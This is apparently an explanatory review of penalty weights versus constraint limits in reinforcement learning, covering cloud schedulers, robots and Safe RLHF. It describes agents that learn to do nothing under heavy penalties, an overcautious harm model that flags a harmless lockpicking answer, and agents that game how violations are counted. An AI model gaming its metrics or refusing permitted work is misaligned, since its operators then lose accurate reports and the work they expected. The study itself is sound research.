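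A larger penalty also does little to prevent violations while the agent is still learning. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, a 2024 study of penalties in control, the violation rate during training was 82.8% with no penalty, 78.0% with a penalty of 0.01, 67.0% with a penalty of 0.1 and 74.5% with a penalty of 1.

### Learning to do nothing

In the remedy task in *HASARD*, the agent trained with a penalty of 2 stood still because training failed to find the best policy for its reward. A rough score for each agent under that penalty, ignoring discounting, is its reward minus twice its cost. The agent that stood still scored 0.00 − 2 × 0.03 = −0.06. The agent trained with a penalty of 0.5 would have scored 57.04 − 2 × 23.06 = 10.92, and another agent, whose penalty adjusted itself during training, would have scored 38.19 − 2 × 4.90 = 28.39.

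A very large penalty can make the agent stop moving, probably because it picks up hazardous items almost as easily as useful ones early in training, so moving around loses reward on average.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports the same problem from tightening a limit on violations. Failures became rarer and the agent more cautious, until it didn't move at all at the tightest limit, 0.01. The paper attributes this to heavy penalties early in training, which leave the agent with data from only a few situations. Resetting a different kind of agent to make it less cautious caused many more failures during training.

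*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an "inaction trap" that language-model agents can fall into. Its agents learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the reward for success is the same for all of them, so the agents learn only from the penalties, which still differ. The easiest way to avoid penalties is to do nothing. When the agents were trained with penalties and no reward for success, their success rate fell to zero on every seed.

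A penalty can reduce violations without making an agent less productive. Li and Shi added a penalty for destructive actions to the usual reward for success and tested it on a benchmark of shell commands with five seeds. The agents averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 without the penalty, and took about three times as many productive actions. But they rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty, so this result is weak evidence of how penalties affect a capable agent.

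A very large penalty can make inaction the best policy. Suppose a task earns 3 points, and even the most careful attempt breaks the constraint once in a thousand times. With a penalty above 3,000, the agent earns more by refusing every task, and more training won't change that. The designer has to decide whether one violation per thousand tasks is acceptable, and if it is, the penalty has to be below 3,000.

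A large penalty also can't make an agent act on a distinction it is unable to learn. In SafeLife's navigation task, agents could cross either fragile patterns or robust ones that recover from damage. Weights & Biases found that larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but the agents did not reliably choose the robust route at any setting.

### Rare penalties make noisy lessons

Learning algorithms estimate the value of an action from the rewards that follow it. Suppose postponing a certain kind of job makes it late once in a thousand times, and each late job incurs a penalty of 5,000 points. The true average penalty is then 5 points per postponement. But an agent that postpones 1,000 such jobs has a 37% chance of seeing no late jobs, in which case it will estimate the average penalty as zero. If it sees two, it will estimate 10 points, twice the true average.

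The standard deviation of the penalty is about 158 points per postponement, so the agent needs roughly 25,000 attempts to estimate the average penalty to within a point. With a penalty of 50, the standard deviation is 1.6 and three attempts would be enough. The larger penalty makes late jobs matter more, but it also adds noise that can hide ordinary savings of a few points.

Kalweit and colleagues note that a penalty of minus infinity would be the strongest possible signal, and they use one in a small task where the agent can store a separate value for every action. They warn that with neural networks, the added variance can make training unstable. *CSPO* likewise links large penalty coefficients to noisier updates and overly cautious behaviour.

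### When the other terms become too faint

A large penalty can also outweigh the rest of the reward. In the version of the landmark task that rewards few moves, Ni and colleagues deducted 0.12 points per move. At a penalty of 10.5, one collision counted as much as about 88 moves. At 105, it counted as much as 875, although the three agents together can make only 75 moves in an episode. The agents had little reason to make fewer moves until they had almost eliminated collisions.

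Normalising the reward makes this worse. Training software for language models often takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for a group of attempts, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, a model might make four attempts at a task worth 1 point. Two succeed without breaking a rule, one fails without breaking a rule, and one succeeds but breaks a rule.

| Attempt | Normalised score, penalty 2 | Normalised score, penalty 100 |
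|---|---|---|
| Succeeds cleanly (two attempts) | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Fails, breaks no rule | −0.30 | 0.56 |
| Succeeds, breaks a rule | −1.51 | −1.73 |

Multiplying the penalty by fifty barely changes the score of the attempt that broke the rule, but it gives the harmless failure almost as much credit as a success. Li and Shi avoid this by normalising the penalty and the success reward separately before combining them.

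Other processing steps can cancel the increase entirely. If the software clips each step's reward at −10, the agent receives −10 whether the penalty is 50 or 500, and whether one job is late or five are late in the same step. Changing the units of the cost has a similar effect. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found that the necessary penalty weight varies inversely with the scale of the cost it multiplies. When the researchers reduced the cost of falling into a hole, they needed a larger weight to get similar behaviour.

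In one design, a larger penalty can even encourage violations. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) analyses a method that handles some constraints by multiplying the reward by a factor that gets closer to zero as the violation gets worse. Suppose a step earns 2 points for progress and loses 3 for straining a motor, for a total of −1. A violation that shrinks the reward by 90% turns this into −0.1, so the agent gains 0.9 points by breaking the constraint. If the penalty for strain were 30 instead of 3, the agent would gain 25.2 points. The paper rewrites the reward so that it is never negative, so shrinking it cannot benefit the agent.

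### Why a good weight goes stale

These problems are a reason to keep the penalty only slightly above the break-even point, as Ni and colleagues do. Their break-even point is fixed because it depends on a reward they chose, but a scheduler's break-even point changes with electricity prices, the carbon intensity of the grid and the load on the cluster.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (Lee, Prabawa and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tariff of $0.30 per kilowatt-hour around midday, $0.03 in the late evening and $0.10 at other times. Moving a 500-kilowatt-hour job from midday to late evening saves $135, while moving it from an ordinary hour saves $35. Suppose a designer had set the penalty for a late job at the equivalent of $100 when the midday price was only $0.20. The largest saving was then $85, so running a job late was never worth the penalty.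 Once the midday price reaches $0.30, moving a midday job can save more than the penalty, although nobody has changed the reward function.

An agent doesn't necessarily respond to the new prices immediately. If its training has ended, its policy stays the same, though it may act differently when given unfamiliar prices. The new incentive takes full effect when somebody retrains the agent on recent data, a step that looks like routine maintenance.

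Carbon savings can change in the same way. As a region adds solar power, the gap between its clean and dirty hours can widen, so waiting saves more. Load changes the risk that a postponed job will run late. If one postponed job in ten runs late, the penalty must be above 18 to deter a wait that saves 1.8 points. On a busy cluster where half of them run late, it only needs to be above 3.6. A penalty tuned during a busy month can therefore be too small in a quiet one, although fewer of the postponed jobs will then be late.

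*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) already listed changing conditions and poorly specified or multi-part rewards among nine obstacles to practical use, and mentioned data centres as an example of a real system. But live systems have provided little evidence of how quickly weights become outdated. According to *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026), operators still don't use reinforcement learning at scale to manage cloud services, after more than a decade of research.

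The simulated evidence mostly concerns policies, with the weights held fixed. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested their autoscaling agents on five traffic patterns that differed from the training traffic. A designer can leave a margin for changing conditions. A penalty set at three times the break-even value would still be large enough if the savings doubled, but setting it at a thousand times that value would bring back the training problems.

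### Cloud and data-centre results from 2026

Karastoyanov (2026) trained agents to choose the size of virtual machines, which are simulated computers rented in the cloud, and compared three reward designs with five seeds each, using ten virtual machines and workload records from Alibaba. Agents trained with a single unified reward broke the service-level agreement 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 2.43% for a simple threshold rule. The other two designs treated resources such as memory separately and became unstable when memory was nearly full.

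Karastoyanov concludes that reward design matters more for compliance than the learning algorithm, but the experiment used only one algorithm, PPO, so it can't show which matters more. The reward designs also differed in form, so the results don't isolate the effect of penalty size. Even under the best design, the violation rate varied widely across the five runs, with a mean of 1.1% and a standard deviation of 2.11 percentage points. Because a violation rate can't be negative, a spread this large probably means that one run had a rate near 5% and the others almost none. The difference between this design and the threshold rule was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

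Lee and colleagues varied the ratio of the weight on electricity cost to the weight on carbon for agents that run three data centres. A higher ratio lowered the electricity bill and raised emissions. They don't state how many ratios or seeds this analysis covers, though their training curves average three seeds. They chose a ratio of 0.02 as a balanced setting. This values carbon at $50 per kilogram if the reward uses kilograms, as in their formula, or $50 per tonne if it uses tonnes, as in their results table. The second value is much closer to real carbon prices.

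The paper also compares these agents with a version that ignored carbon. Over a simulated day, the carbon-aware agents emitted 9.77 tonnes instead of 12.09 and spent $2,085 on electricity instead of $2,555. But they dropped 419 jobs instead of 45, mostly by running out of time before a deadline. The arrival rates imply about 182,000 jobs in the day, so the share of dropped jobs rose from about 0.02% to 0.23%. The carbon-aware version also dropped more jobs with each of the three other learning methods in the paper.

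This comparison changed more than one weight, since the version without carbon also lost the carbon signal from its observations and from the power grid model. Still, it shows how a penalty for dropped jobs that seemed adequate for one set of objectives may be too small after a designer adds another. The carbon-aware agents saved about 6 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each additional dropped job, and part of that saving came from doing 7% less work.

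## Does it help to give the agent a limit and not a penalty?

An operator who can't say how much carbon a late job is worth can often say how many late jobs are acceptable. The figure may already be in a contract. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) uses it directly:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected violations ≤ d

The return no longer contains a penalty, and d is the limit on violations. Tessler and colleagues allow violations to be measured as a discounted sum, an average per step or a probability, and a task can have several limits. For a scheduler that may finish at most 20% of its jobs late, the return is the money and carbon it saves, and d is 0.2.

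Paternain, Chamon and colleagues argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that tuning penalty weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation links a weight to the trained agent's level of violations. With a limit, the designer specifies that level directly. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies limits to video games, where the designer states how often certain events should happen. Its experiments show that hand-built rewards scale poorly as the desired behaviour gets more complex.

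A limit on late jobs replaces only the deadline weight. The reward still adds dollars and kilograms of carbon together, so the designer can still get the exchange rate between them wrong.

### Letting training set the penalty

The usual way to train an agent under a limit is to turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust the penalty automatically. This Lagrangian method repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent for a while on reward − λ × violations.
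2. Measure its violations.
3. Change λ to λ + η × (violations − d), or to zero if the result is negative.

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ reacts. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the method requires only small changes to an ordinary algorithm's code.

In the scheduler example, finishing a job late saves 0.4, 1.8 or 5.0 points, depending on its type. The limit on the share of late jobs is 0.2, the step size is 5, and λ starts at 2. If the agent finds the best policy for the current penalty in every round, then at λ = 2 it finishes only the 5.0-point jobs late. These are 33% of all jobs, which exceeds the limit by 0.133, so λ rises by 5 × 0.133 = 0.67.

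| Round | λ | Share of jobs late | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 33% | +0.67 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 33% | +0.67 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 33% | +0.67 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 33% | +0.67 |
| 5 | 4.67 | 33% | +0.67 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 0% | −1.00 |
| 7 | 4.33 | 33% | +0.67 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 33% | +0.67 |
| 9 | 5.67 | 0% | −1.00 |
| 10 | 4.67 | 33% | +0.67 |

In round 8 the two policies tie, and the table assumes the agent picks the late one. Round 10 has the same λ as round 5, so rounds 5 to 9 repeat forever. Over those five rounds, λ averages 5.0, the late share 20%, and the saving 1.0 point per job, which is the most the limit allows.

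However, no single round has 20% of jobs late. If the designer keeps the policy from round 9, the scheduler finishes everything on time and saves nothing. The policy from round 10 finishes a third of the jobs late.

A smaller step size keeps λ steadier later on but allows more late jobs while λ climbs. As long as λ stays above zero, its total rise equals the step size η times the accumulated excess over the limit. With 1,000 jobs per round and a step size of 5, the climb from 2 to 5 therefore takes 3 / 5 × 1,000 = 600 late jobs beyond the allowance. A step size of 0.5 would keep λ closer to 5.0 later on, but the climb would take 45 rounds and 6,000 excess late jobs. With a step size of 50, λ soon settles into a cycle of 0, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Every job is late in one round out of five, and no jobs are late in the other four. The average late rate is still 20%, but the saving drops to 0.48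 points per job.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that, in practice, Lagrangian methods are sensitive to this setting too, and that a poor choice often makes training unstable or balances safety and performance badly.

### The first results with deep networks

The deep-learning version of the method goes back to Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2018. In RCPO, the network that estimates future reward changes fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and λ changes slowest of all, so the agent has mostly adapted to one penalty before the penalty changes again. The policy trains on a discounted penalty at each step, while λ is updated using the constraint the designer stated, such as a limit on average torque over a run.

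The process provably ends at a policy within the limit if every policy where minimizing the discounted penalty can get stuck is also within the limit. For a robot, applying no torque is one such policy. This assumption is hard to check for a large network.

The next table compares RCPO, in their robot experiments with a 25% torque limit, with the best fixed coefficient (out of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100) that kept torque within the limit.

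| Robot | RCPO, torque | RCPO, reward | Best compliant coefficient | Its torque | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 72.7 | 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1,138.5 | 0.1 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | none | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 |

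RCPO came close to the limit on five robots, though it ended slightly above it on three. HalfCheetah benefited most, keeping about half of its unpenalised reward. Walker2d did better with no penalty, respecting the limit and earning more than five times as much reward as with RCPO. Its torque may have been too high early in training, which would have raised λ before the robot learned to walk.

The comparison also favors RCPO, because the fixed coefficients jump from 0.00001 to 0.1. A designer tuning the coefficient by hand for HalfCheetah would surely have tried values in between.

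### Why one number per limit can be enough

The method searches over penalties, so it can find the best constrained result only if some penalty leads there. For the three-job scheduler, the Lagrangian is saving − λ × (late share − 0.2). At any penalty λ, the highest value a policy can reach is at least the best saving within the limit, because a policy that respects the limit loses nothing through the second term. This maximum is 2.4 points per job at λ = 0, 1.43 at λ = 1.8, 1.0 at λ = 5.0 and 1.2 at λ = 6. Its minimum over λ is 1.0, which equals the best saving within the limit. The *duality gap*, the difference between these two values, is therefore zero.

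Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. This holds even though the return is a non-convex function of the policy. Their proof uses the fact that, for any two policies and any chosen point between their returns and violations, a third policy achieves that point. Each further loosening of the limit therefore brings no more gain than the last, which is enough to make the gap zero. They also show that using a neural network loses little if the network can closely imitate any policy.

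The result fails without mixing, when the scheduler has to treat all jobs of a type alike. The only way to stay within the 20% limit is then to finish every job on time, which saves nothing. The lowest penalised value is still 1.0, so the gap is 1.0 point per job.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another exception. The gap can be above zero when the designer knows the environment's probabilities only within a range and wants good results even in the worst case. In the paper's example, the gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. An operator who wants a deadline guarantee that covers uncertain demand is in this position.

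The requirement that some policy stay strictly below the limit also matters in practice. Suppose broken machines make 25% of jobs late whatever the scheduler does. With a limit of 20% and a step size of 5, λ rises by at least 0.25 in every round and never stops. Ramirez and colleagues consider a multiplier that keeps growing a useful sign that no policy can meet the limit. A fixed penalty doesn't provide this sign.

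A limit of zero fails the same requirement, since no policy has fewer than zero violations. The multiplier can therefore never fall. This is harmless in the three-job example, where λ passes 5.0 and stays there, but if an agent still makes occasional mistakes, λ will keep rising until it causes the same training problems as a very large penalty.

Designers often cap λ to prevent this. If λ reaches the cap, the agent trains with a fixed penalty again. Somebody also has to choose the cap, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* set it using its sweep of fixed penalties, the kind of search an adaptive multiplier is supposed to replace.

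### Violations during training

The multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of update can keep the penalty at zero until average violations exceed the limit, and can lag behind the policy when measurements arrive late. The resulting violations waste only computing time in a simulator, but on a live cluster customers would wait for the excess late jobs.

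The agent also takes time to respond to λ. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the usual method on their patrol problem, in which an agent should stay in a region once that region's multiplier, λ, is the largest and above 1. λ passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the agent changed its behaviour only after about 390,000. Meanwhile λ kept rising, which made the next swing larger.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treat this as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update corresponds to integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. They add one term for the current excess and another for its trend, so the penalty rises sooner when violations increase and falls sooner when they decrease. This damps the oscillation, and their method set a new record on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

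Damping can lead training to a compromise that no fixed penalty produces. Ramirez and colleagues tested it on their cosine problem, where every fixed penalty leads to one of the two extreme angles. Plain multiplier updates never converged, but with enough damping they reached the correct angle at every limit tested. In principle, damping could also lead an agent whose policy changes in small steps to settle on running 60% of the 5.0 jobs late.

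Damping doesn't reliably help, though. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the damped and plain methods on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that make violations deviate from their intended path, so that the multiplier can compensate. It treats the plain and damped methods as special cases of its own method and reports less oscillation, but so far only in simulation.

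### When the average hides the worst days

A CMDP limits expected violations, but the agent can still concentrate them in a short period. A scheduler that may finish 20% of a month's jobs late can be late on every job for six days and on none for the other 24. Singh and colleagues consider an average limit sufficient for something like a power or bandwidth budget, where a good day makes up for a bad one, but they object to it for harms that later good behavior can't undo.

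Their Craftax experiment also included an agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier and a limit of 0.5 killings per episode. It earned nearly the same average reward as the agent whose reward largely stopped counting after a second killing. The Lagrangian agent killed more than once in 1.3% of episodes, and the other agent in 0.4%. In a second task, which limited how much wood an agent could harvest, the corresponding shares were 55% and 10%. This second result is less certain because one training run collapsed.

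Jiang and colleagues limit each episode separately by adding the number of violations so far to the state. Suppose a scheduler is allowed to finish up to ten jobs late per day. The first ten late jobs carry no penalty. The eleventh brings a penalty of 11λ, and each later one adds another λ. With an infinite λ, the best policy never exceeds the daily limit.

They also prove how large λ must be to keep the risk of a bad day below a chosen level:

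λ ≥ (best return with no limit − best return that never exceeds it) / (accepted risk × limit)

If ignoring the limit would earn 50 more points a day, a λ of 50 / (0.1 × 10) = 50 is enough to keep the risk below 10%, and a λ of 500 is enough to keep it below 1%. In practice, the researchers start with a high λ and lower it by 5% at a time while recent episodes stay within the limit.

*Saute RL* puts the remaining allowance in the state instead. The next table gives its results, measured during training, for Car Goal, in which a simulated car has to reach a target without running into hazards.

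| Agent | Task score | Average cost per episode | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Damped Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Remaining allowance in the state | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The Lagrangian agents hardly improved on the unconstrained one, and the damped version had the worst tail. With the allowance in its state, the car had no cost in at least 99% of episodes, though its task score was slightly lower. Its average cost of 0.22 must therefore come from the remaining 1% or less of episodes, in which the cost averaged at least 22.

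Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multiplier, λ, while the agent operates, and they include it in the state. During training, the agent encounters many values of λ and learns what to do at each. In operation, λ then tracks how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements. In a test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. The guarantee applies only over the long run, so the agent could still break a daily limit.

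This design also helps when a penalty weight becomes outdated. Suppose a new tariff doubles every saving in the three-job example, so the correct multiplier rises from 5.0 to 10.0. With a step size of 5, λ would reach 10.0 in about eight rounds, and a third of the jobs would run late during those rounds. This requires the agent to have trained with such values of λ. If the designer instead freezes λ when training ends, the limit no longer has any effect, and the scheduler has an ordinary fixed penalty.

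### Comparisons with fixed penalties

The most direct comparison comes from supervised learning. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier in a Lagrangian method. The 14 smallest penalties left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The Lagrangian method hit the target with the 15 largest step sizes, but the five smallest raised the multiplier too slowly.

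At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the limit. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time. A finer search between penalties of 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable value, so the multiplier's main advantage is that one training run replaces several. Reinforcement learning is noisier than this task, so a smaller share of step sizes may work there.

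The Craftax results support this reading. When Singh and colleagues plotted average reward against average killings, fixed penalties and Lagrangian limits fell on the same curve. In the worst tenth of episodes, the Lagrangian agent averaged 1.14 killings, against 2.20 for the fixed-penalty agent with the most similar reward. But that penalty was weaker, and its agent killed about twice as often overall. With the right value, a fixed penalty seems to do almost as well as a limit. A stricter one brought the average in the worst tenth down to 1.18, with about 4% less reward than the Lagrangian agent.

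In *Energy-Efficient Task Scheduling for Data Centers via Dual-agent Constrained Semi-MDP Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ye and Strbac report strong results with a limit on lateness but no multiplier. One agent picks a task and another assigns it to a server. As a safety mechanism, a separate network predicts future deadline violations and moves urgent tasks up the queue. On jobs from Alibaba's 2020 records, the final violation was 0.18 against a tolerance of 0.25, and energy cost 1.07% more than in the best possible schedule. Without the safety mechanism, the violation was 1.11.

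That compares a safety mechanism with none, so it doesn't show how a well-chosen penalty would have performed. The version without the mechanism was also further from the best possible cost, at 3.85%. If its costs were higher, as the ranking in the paper suggests, it was poorly trained, because an agent that is free to miss deadlines could have copied the compliant schedule. Serving tasks in order of arrival also stayed within the tolerance, but its cost was 28.65% from the optimum.

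### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Researchers have also tested limits on language models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model learns from people's judgments to score answers, and its single score has to balance helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the two separately and trained a separate model to score each. They then used an adaptive multiplier to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small model by current standards, they found that human evaluators rated its answers more helpful and less harmful than before. They also report a better balance than with a fixed weighting.

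One method of training a language model limits the average harm score of its answers. The aim was for every answer to score below zero, but standard methods can't ensure that. Under an average limit, nine harmless answers that score −1 each can offset one answer with a harm score of 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets even the average limit.

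Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for a return to a fixed penalty, applied only to the excess over the limit. A Lagrangian method can guarantee the limit only for an average over many training iterations, and nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. They prove that with a fixed coefficient of at least R / ε, where R is the largest possible reward, the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. For R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the coefficient would need to be at least 1,000. In their experiments they used a moderate value without calculating R, so the proof may not cover the models they trained.

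Human evaluators preferred the new model's answers to those of earlier methods in about 60% of comparisons. The experiment changed both the harm model and the penalty, so we can't attribute the preference to either change alone. The training objective also still explicitly limits average harm. The result is evidence against adaptive multipliers, but it gives little support to an ordinary weighted sum.

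### What the designer can still get wrong

A limit can be as arbitrary as a penalty weight. The tolerance of 0.25 in the data-centre experiment equals the simulator's smallest unit of time, apparently a quarter of an hour, and nothing suggests that a customer asked for it.

The limit also doesn't control whose jobs are late. With a 20% limit, the three-job scheduler finishes 60% of the jobs of the 5.0 type late. If those jobs all belong to one customer, that customer gets very poor service even though the scheduler meets its limit. The designer can give each customer a separate limit, with a separate multiplier.

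Violations within the limit may still do harm. Suppose each late job does the operator 3 points of harm and the limit is 50%. The agent will run all of the 5.0 type late, then reach the limit by running half of the 1.8 type late, and each late job of the 1.8 type leaves the operator 1.2 points worse off. Here the operator needs both a limit and a penalty of 3 in the reward.

How the designer counts violations matters just as much. If a job one minute late counts the same as a job one week late, the agent has no reason to hurry once the deadline has passed. If the share of late jobs is based only on finished jobs, the agent can lower it by never finishing a late job. A limit on total minutes late avoids both problems if late jobs keep adding minutes until they are finished, but it allows many small delays.

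For language models, a trained model determines what counts as a violation. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who wanted a character to pick a lock. The answer only suggested calling a locksmith or waiting, yet the harm model from *Safe RLHF* scored it as unsafe, apparently because of words such as "lockpick". They also blame training on comparisons between pairs of answers. Five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so training the model to rank one safe answer below another can make it score the lower one as unsafe. Their own harm model, trained only on the labels, matched human judgments about 92% of the time. Those labels count any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, and a company serving locksmiths might well define "unsafe" differently.

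## What else can protect the constraint?

Lagrangian training adjusts a penalty until the agent meets a stated limit. Designers have also tried changing the weights by other rules, letting the operator choose among trained policies, and removing the violating action from the agent's options.

### Weights that react to violations

In *SLA-MORL* (2025), Mostafa, Mohan and Wang describe an agent that manages machine-learning training jobs on a shared cluster. At each step it can add or remove one graphics chip and one processor core. The user's priority sets the starting weights on speed, cost and efficient use of the hardware. For a user who wants a balance, the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

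When a job misses a target, such as its deadline or budget, the software adds 0.5 × severity to that target's weight, where severity runs from 0 to 1. It then divides all three weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. After the worst possible deadline violation, the balanced weights become 0.53 for speed, 0.20 for cost and 0.27 for the third target, so speed counts 2.7 times as much as cost, when before they counted equally.

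This extra weight disappears as soon as the violation does, whereas a Lagrange multiplier can stay at the level the limit requires. Suppose a job meets its deadline only if speed counts twice as much as cost. The rule produces that ratio only while the severity is 0.6, so the job has to keep missing its deadline to keep the weight high enough. The rule can never produce a ratio of three. For a user who puts cost first, the weights start at 0.1 on speed and 0.6 on cost, and even the worst deadline violation only makes them equal. The reward also subtracts a separate penalty for violations, but the paper gives no value for it.

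Mostafa and colleagues tested the agent on 13 pairs of models and datasets, including models for satellite data and standard image classifiers. They report a 73.4% improvement in compliance over static baselines, but that figure looks like the compliance rate itself. The same column gives 19.2 for the most basic baseline, whereas the columns for time and cost savings have no entry for it because savings are measured against it. The paper also reports compliance of 61.8%, 77.1% and 82.1% for the three user priorities, which averages 73.7%.

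The paper gives conflicting success rates for the baseline, a fixed allocation chosen once for each workload, so it is unclear how much the agent improved on it. The results table lists 59.1%, which makes the gain 14 percentage points. The text lists 17.4%, 33.8% and 39.2% for the three user priorities, an average of 30%, which makes the gain about 43 points. The agent still failed about a quarter of the time, and 38% of the time when the user's priority was finishing on schedule.

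Replacing the changing weights with fixed ones reduced compliance by 31% on average. The paper doesn't describe any tuning of the fixed weights, so better ones might have reduced compliance by less.

### A second agent to choose the weights

Filippini's system, MAMO, uses a second learning agent to choose the weights. The task is again to keep enough copies of a program ready on a small computing node, with a 5% tolerance for rejected requests. The second agent picks a weight, and the first trains with it for 15,000 iterations. The second agent then receives the average cost and rejection probability and picks a new weight.

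The designer writes the second agent's reward by hand. It is zero if average rejections exceed 5%, and otherwise depends on the cost. The designer therefore no longer has to choose a penalty, but still has to choose the tolerance.

This reward can also be badly defined. The paper sets it equal to the cost when the node complies, although it aims to favour lower-cost configurations. Negating the cost would be worse, because every compliant weight would get a negative reward and every violating weight would get zero, so the second agent would learn to choose weights that break the limit. The reward for compliance has to be positive and fall as the cost rises, for example 1 minus a normalised cost.

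In the test, the node ran one program with at most ten copies, under a load that rose and fell in a regular wave with 10% noise. The weight on rejections started at 0.99 and settled between 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.85, rejections stayed below 5%, and the node used slightly more copies than the best solution computed from a known load. A designer could find a suitable value for this single weight by hand in about seven training runs, halving the range each time. A second agent should be more useful with several weights or changing conditions, but Filippini leaves wider tests and comparisons with other selection methods to later work.

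The second agent also can't distinguish a bad weight from bad training. If the first agent fails to learn and rejects too many requests, the second gets zero reward, whatever weight it chose.

### Letting the operator choose after training

Lee and colleagues report choosing the five weights for their data-centre agents through preliminary experiments, which is common practice. An operator who receives only the finished agent doesn't learn how agents trained with other weights would have behaved. The designer could instead train policies with many different sets of weights, measure how each policy behaves, and let the operator choose one.

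Suppose the three-job scheduler handles 100 jobs of each type. Finishing late saves $2 and 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide on the first type, $6 and 60 kilograms on the second, and $10 and 200 kilograms on the third. At 0.1 points per dollar and 0.02 per kilogram, these are the familiar savings of 0.4, 1.8 and 5.0 points. The operator would see this menu:

| Late jobs | Dollars saved | Carbon dioxide saved | Saved per additional late job |
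|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 kg | $10 and 200 kg |
| 200 | 1,600 | 26,000 kg | $6 and 60 kg |
| 300 | 1,800 | 27,000 kg | $2 and 10 kg |

With a penalty of 1 point, the best policy has 200 late jobs and saves 26,000 kilograms. An operator who saw only that policy would not know that the first 100 late jobs achieved most of the saving. The menu shows this, so an operator who wants at least 100 kilograms for each additional late job would stop at 100, without having to state a weight. Similarly, setting the results of Guillen-Perez and colleagues side by side would show an operator how little carbon their agent saved for all its late jobs.

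Operators may not know what they want until they see such a menu. In engineering design, people may want to redirect a search once they learn which trade-offs are attainable (Artomov, Massoudi and Schiffmann, 2026, *MOON-RL*). Preferences can also change later. For example, a robot should move fast when energy is plentiful and carefully when it is scarce (*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

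Artomov and colleagues note that the compute needed to train one policy per weighting grows in proportion to the number of trade-offs offered, which is the main drawback of this approach. One solution is to train a single model that covers them all.

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this approach for its home feed. The feed ranks items by a weighted sum of predicted outcomes. For each request, an agent picks one of 49 pairs of weights for two of those outcomes, saves and views of related items. Its model predicts the two outcomes separately, and a single setting determines how much each prediction counts. Engineers vary that setting on logged data, plot the results, and let decision makers choose among them. Switching policies then requires only a configuration change, whereas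 the old routine often took weeks or months. In live tests, the system increased successful sessions by 0.13%.

This approach would be harder to apply to a scheduler. Each Pinterest request is a single decision, so the model can predict its outcome without knowing what the agent will do next. Whether postponing a job makes it late depends on the scheduler's later choices, which change with the setting. Also, neither of Pinterest's two outcomes is a constraint.

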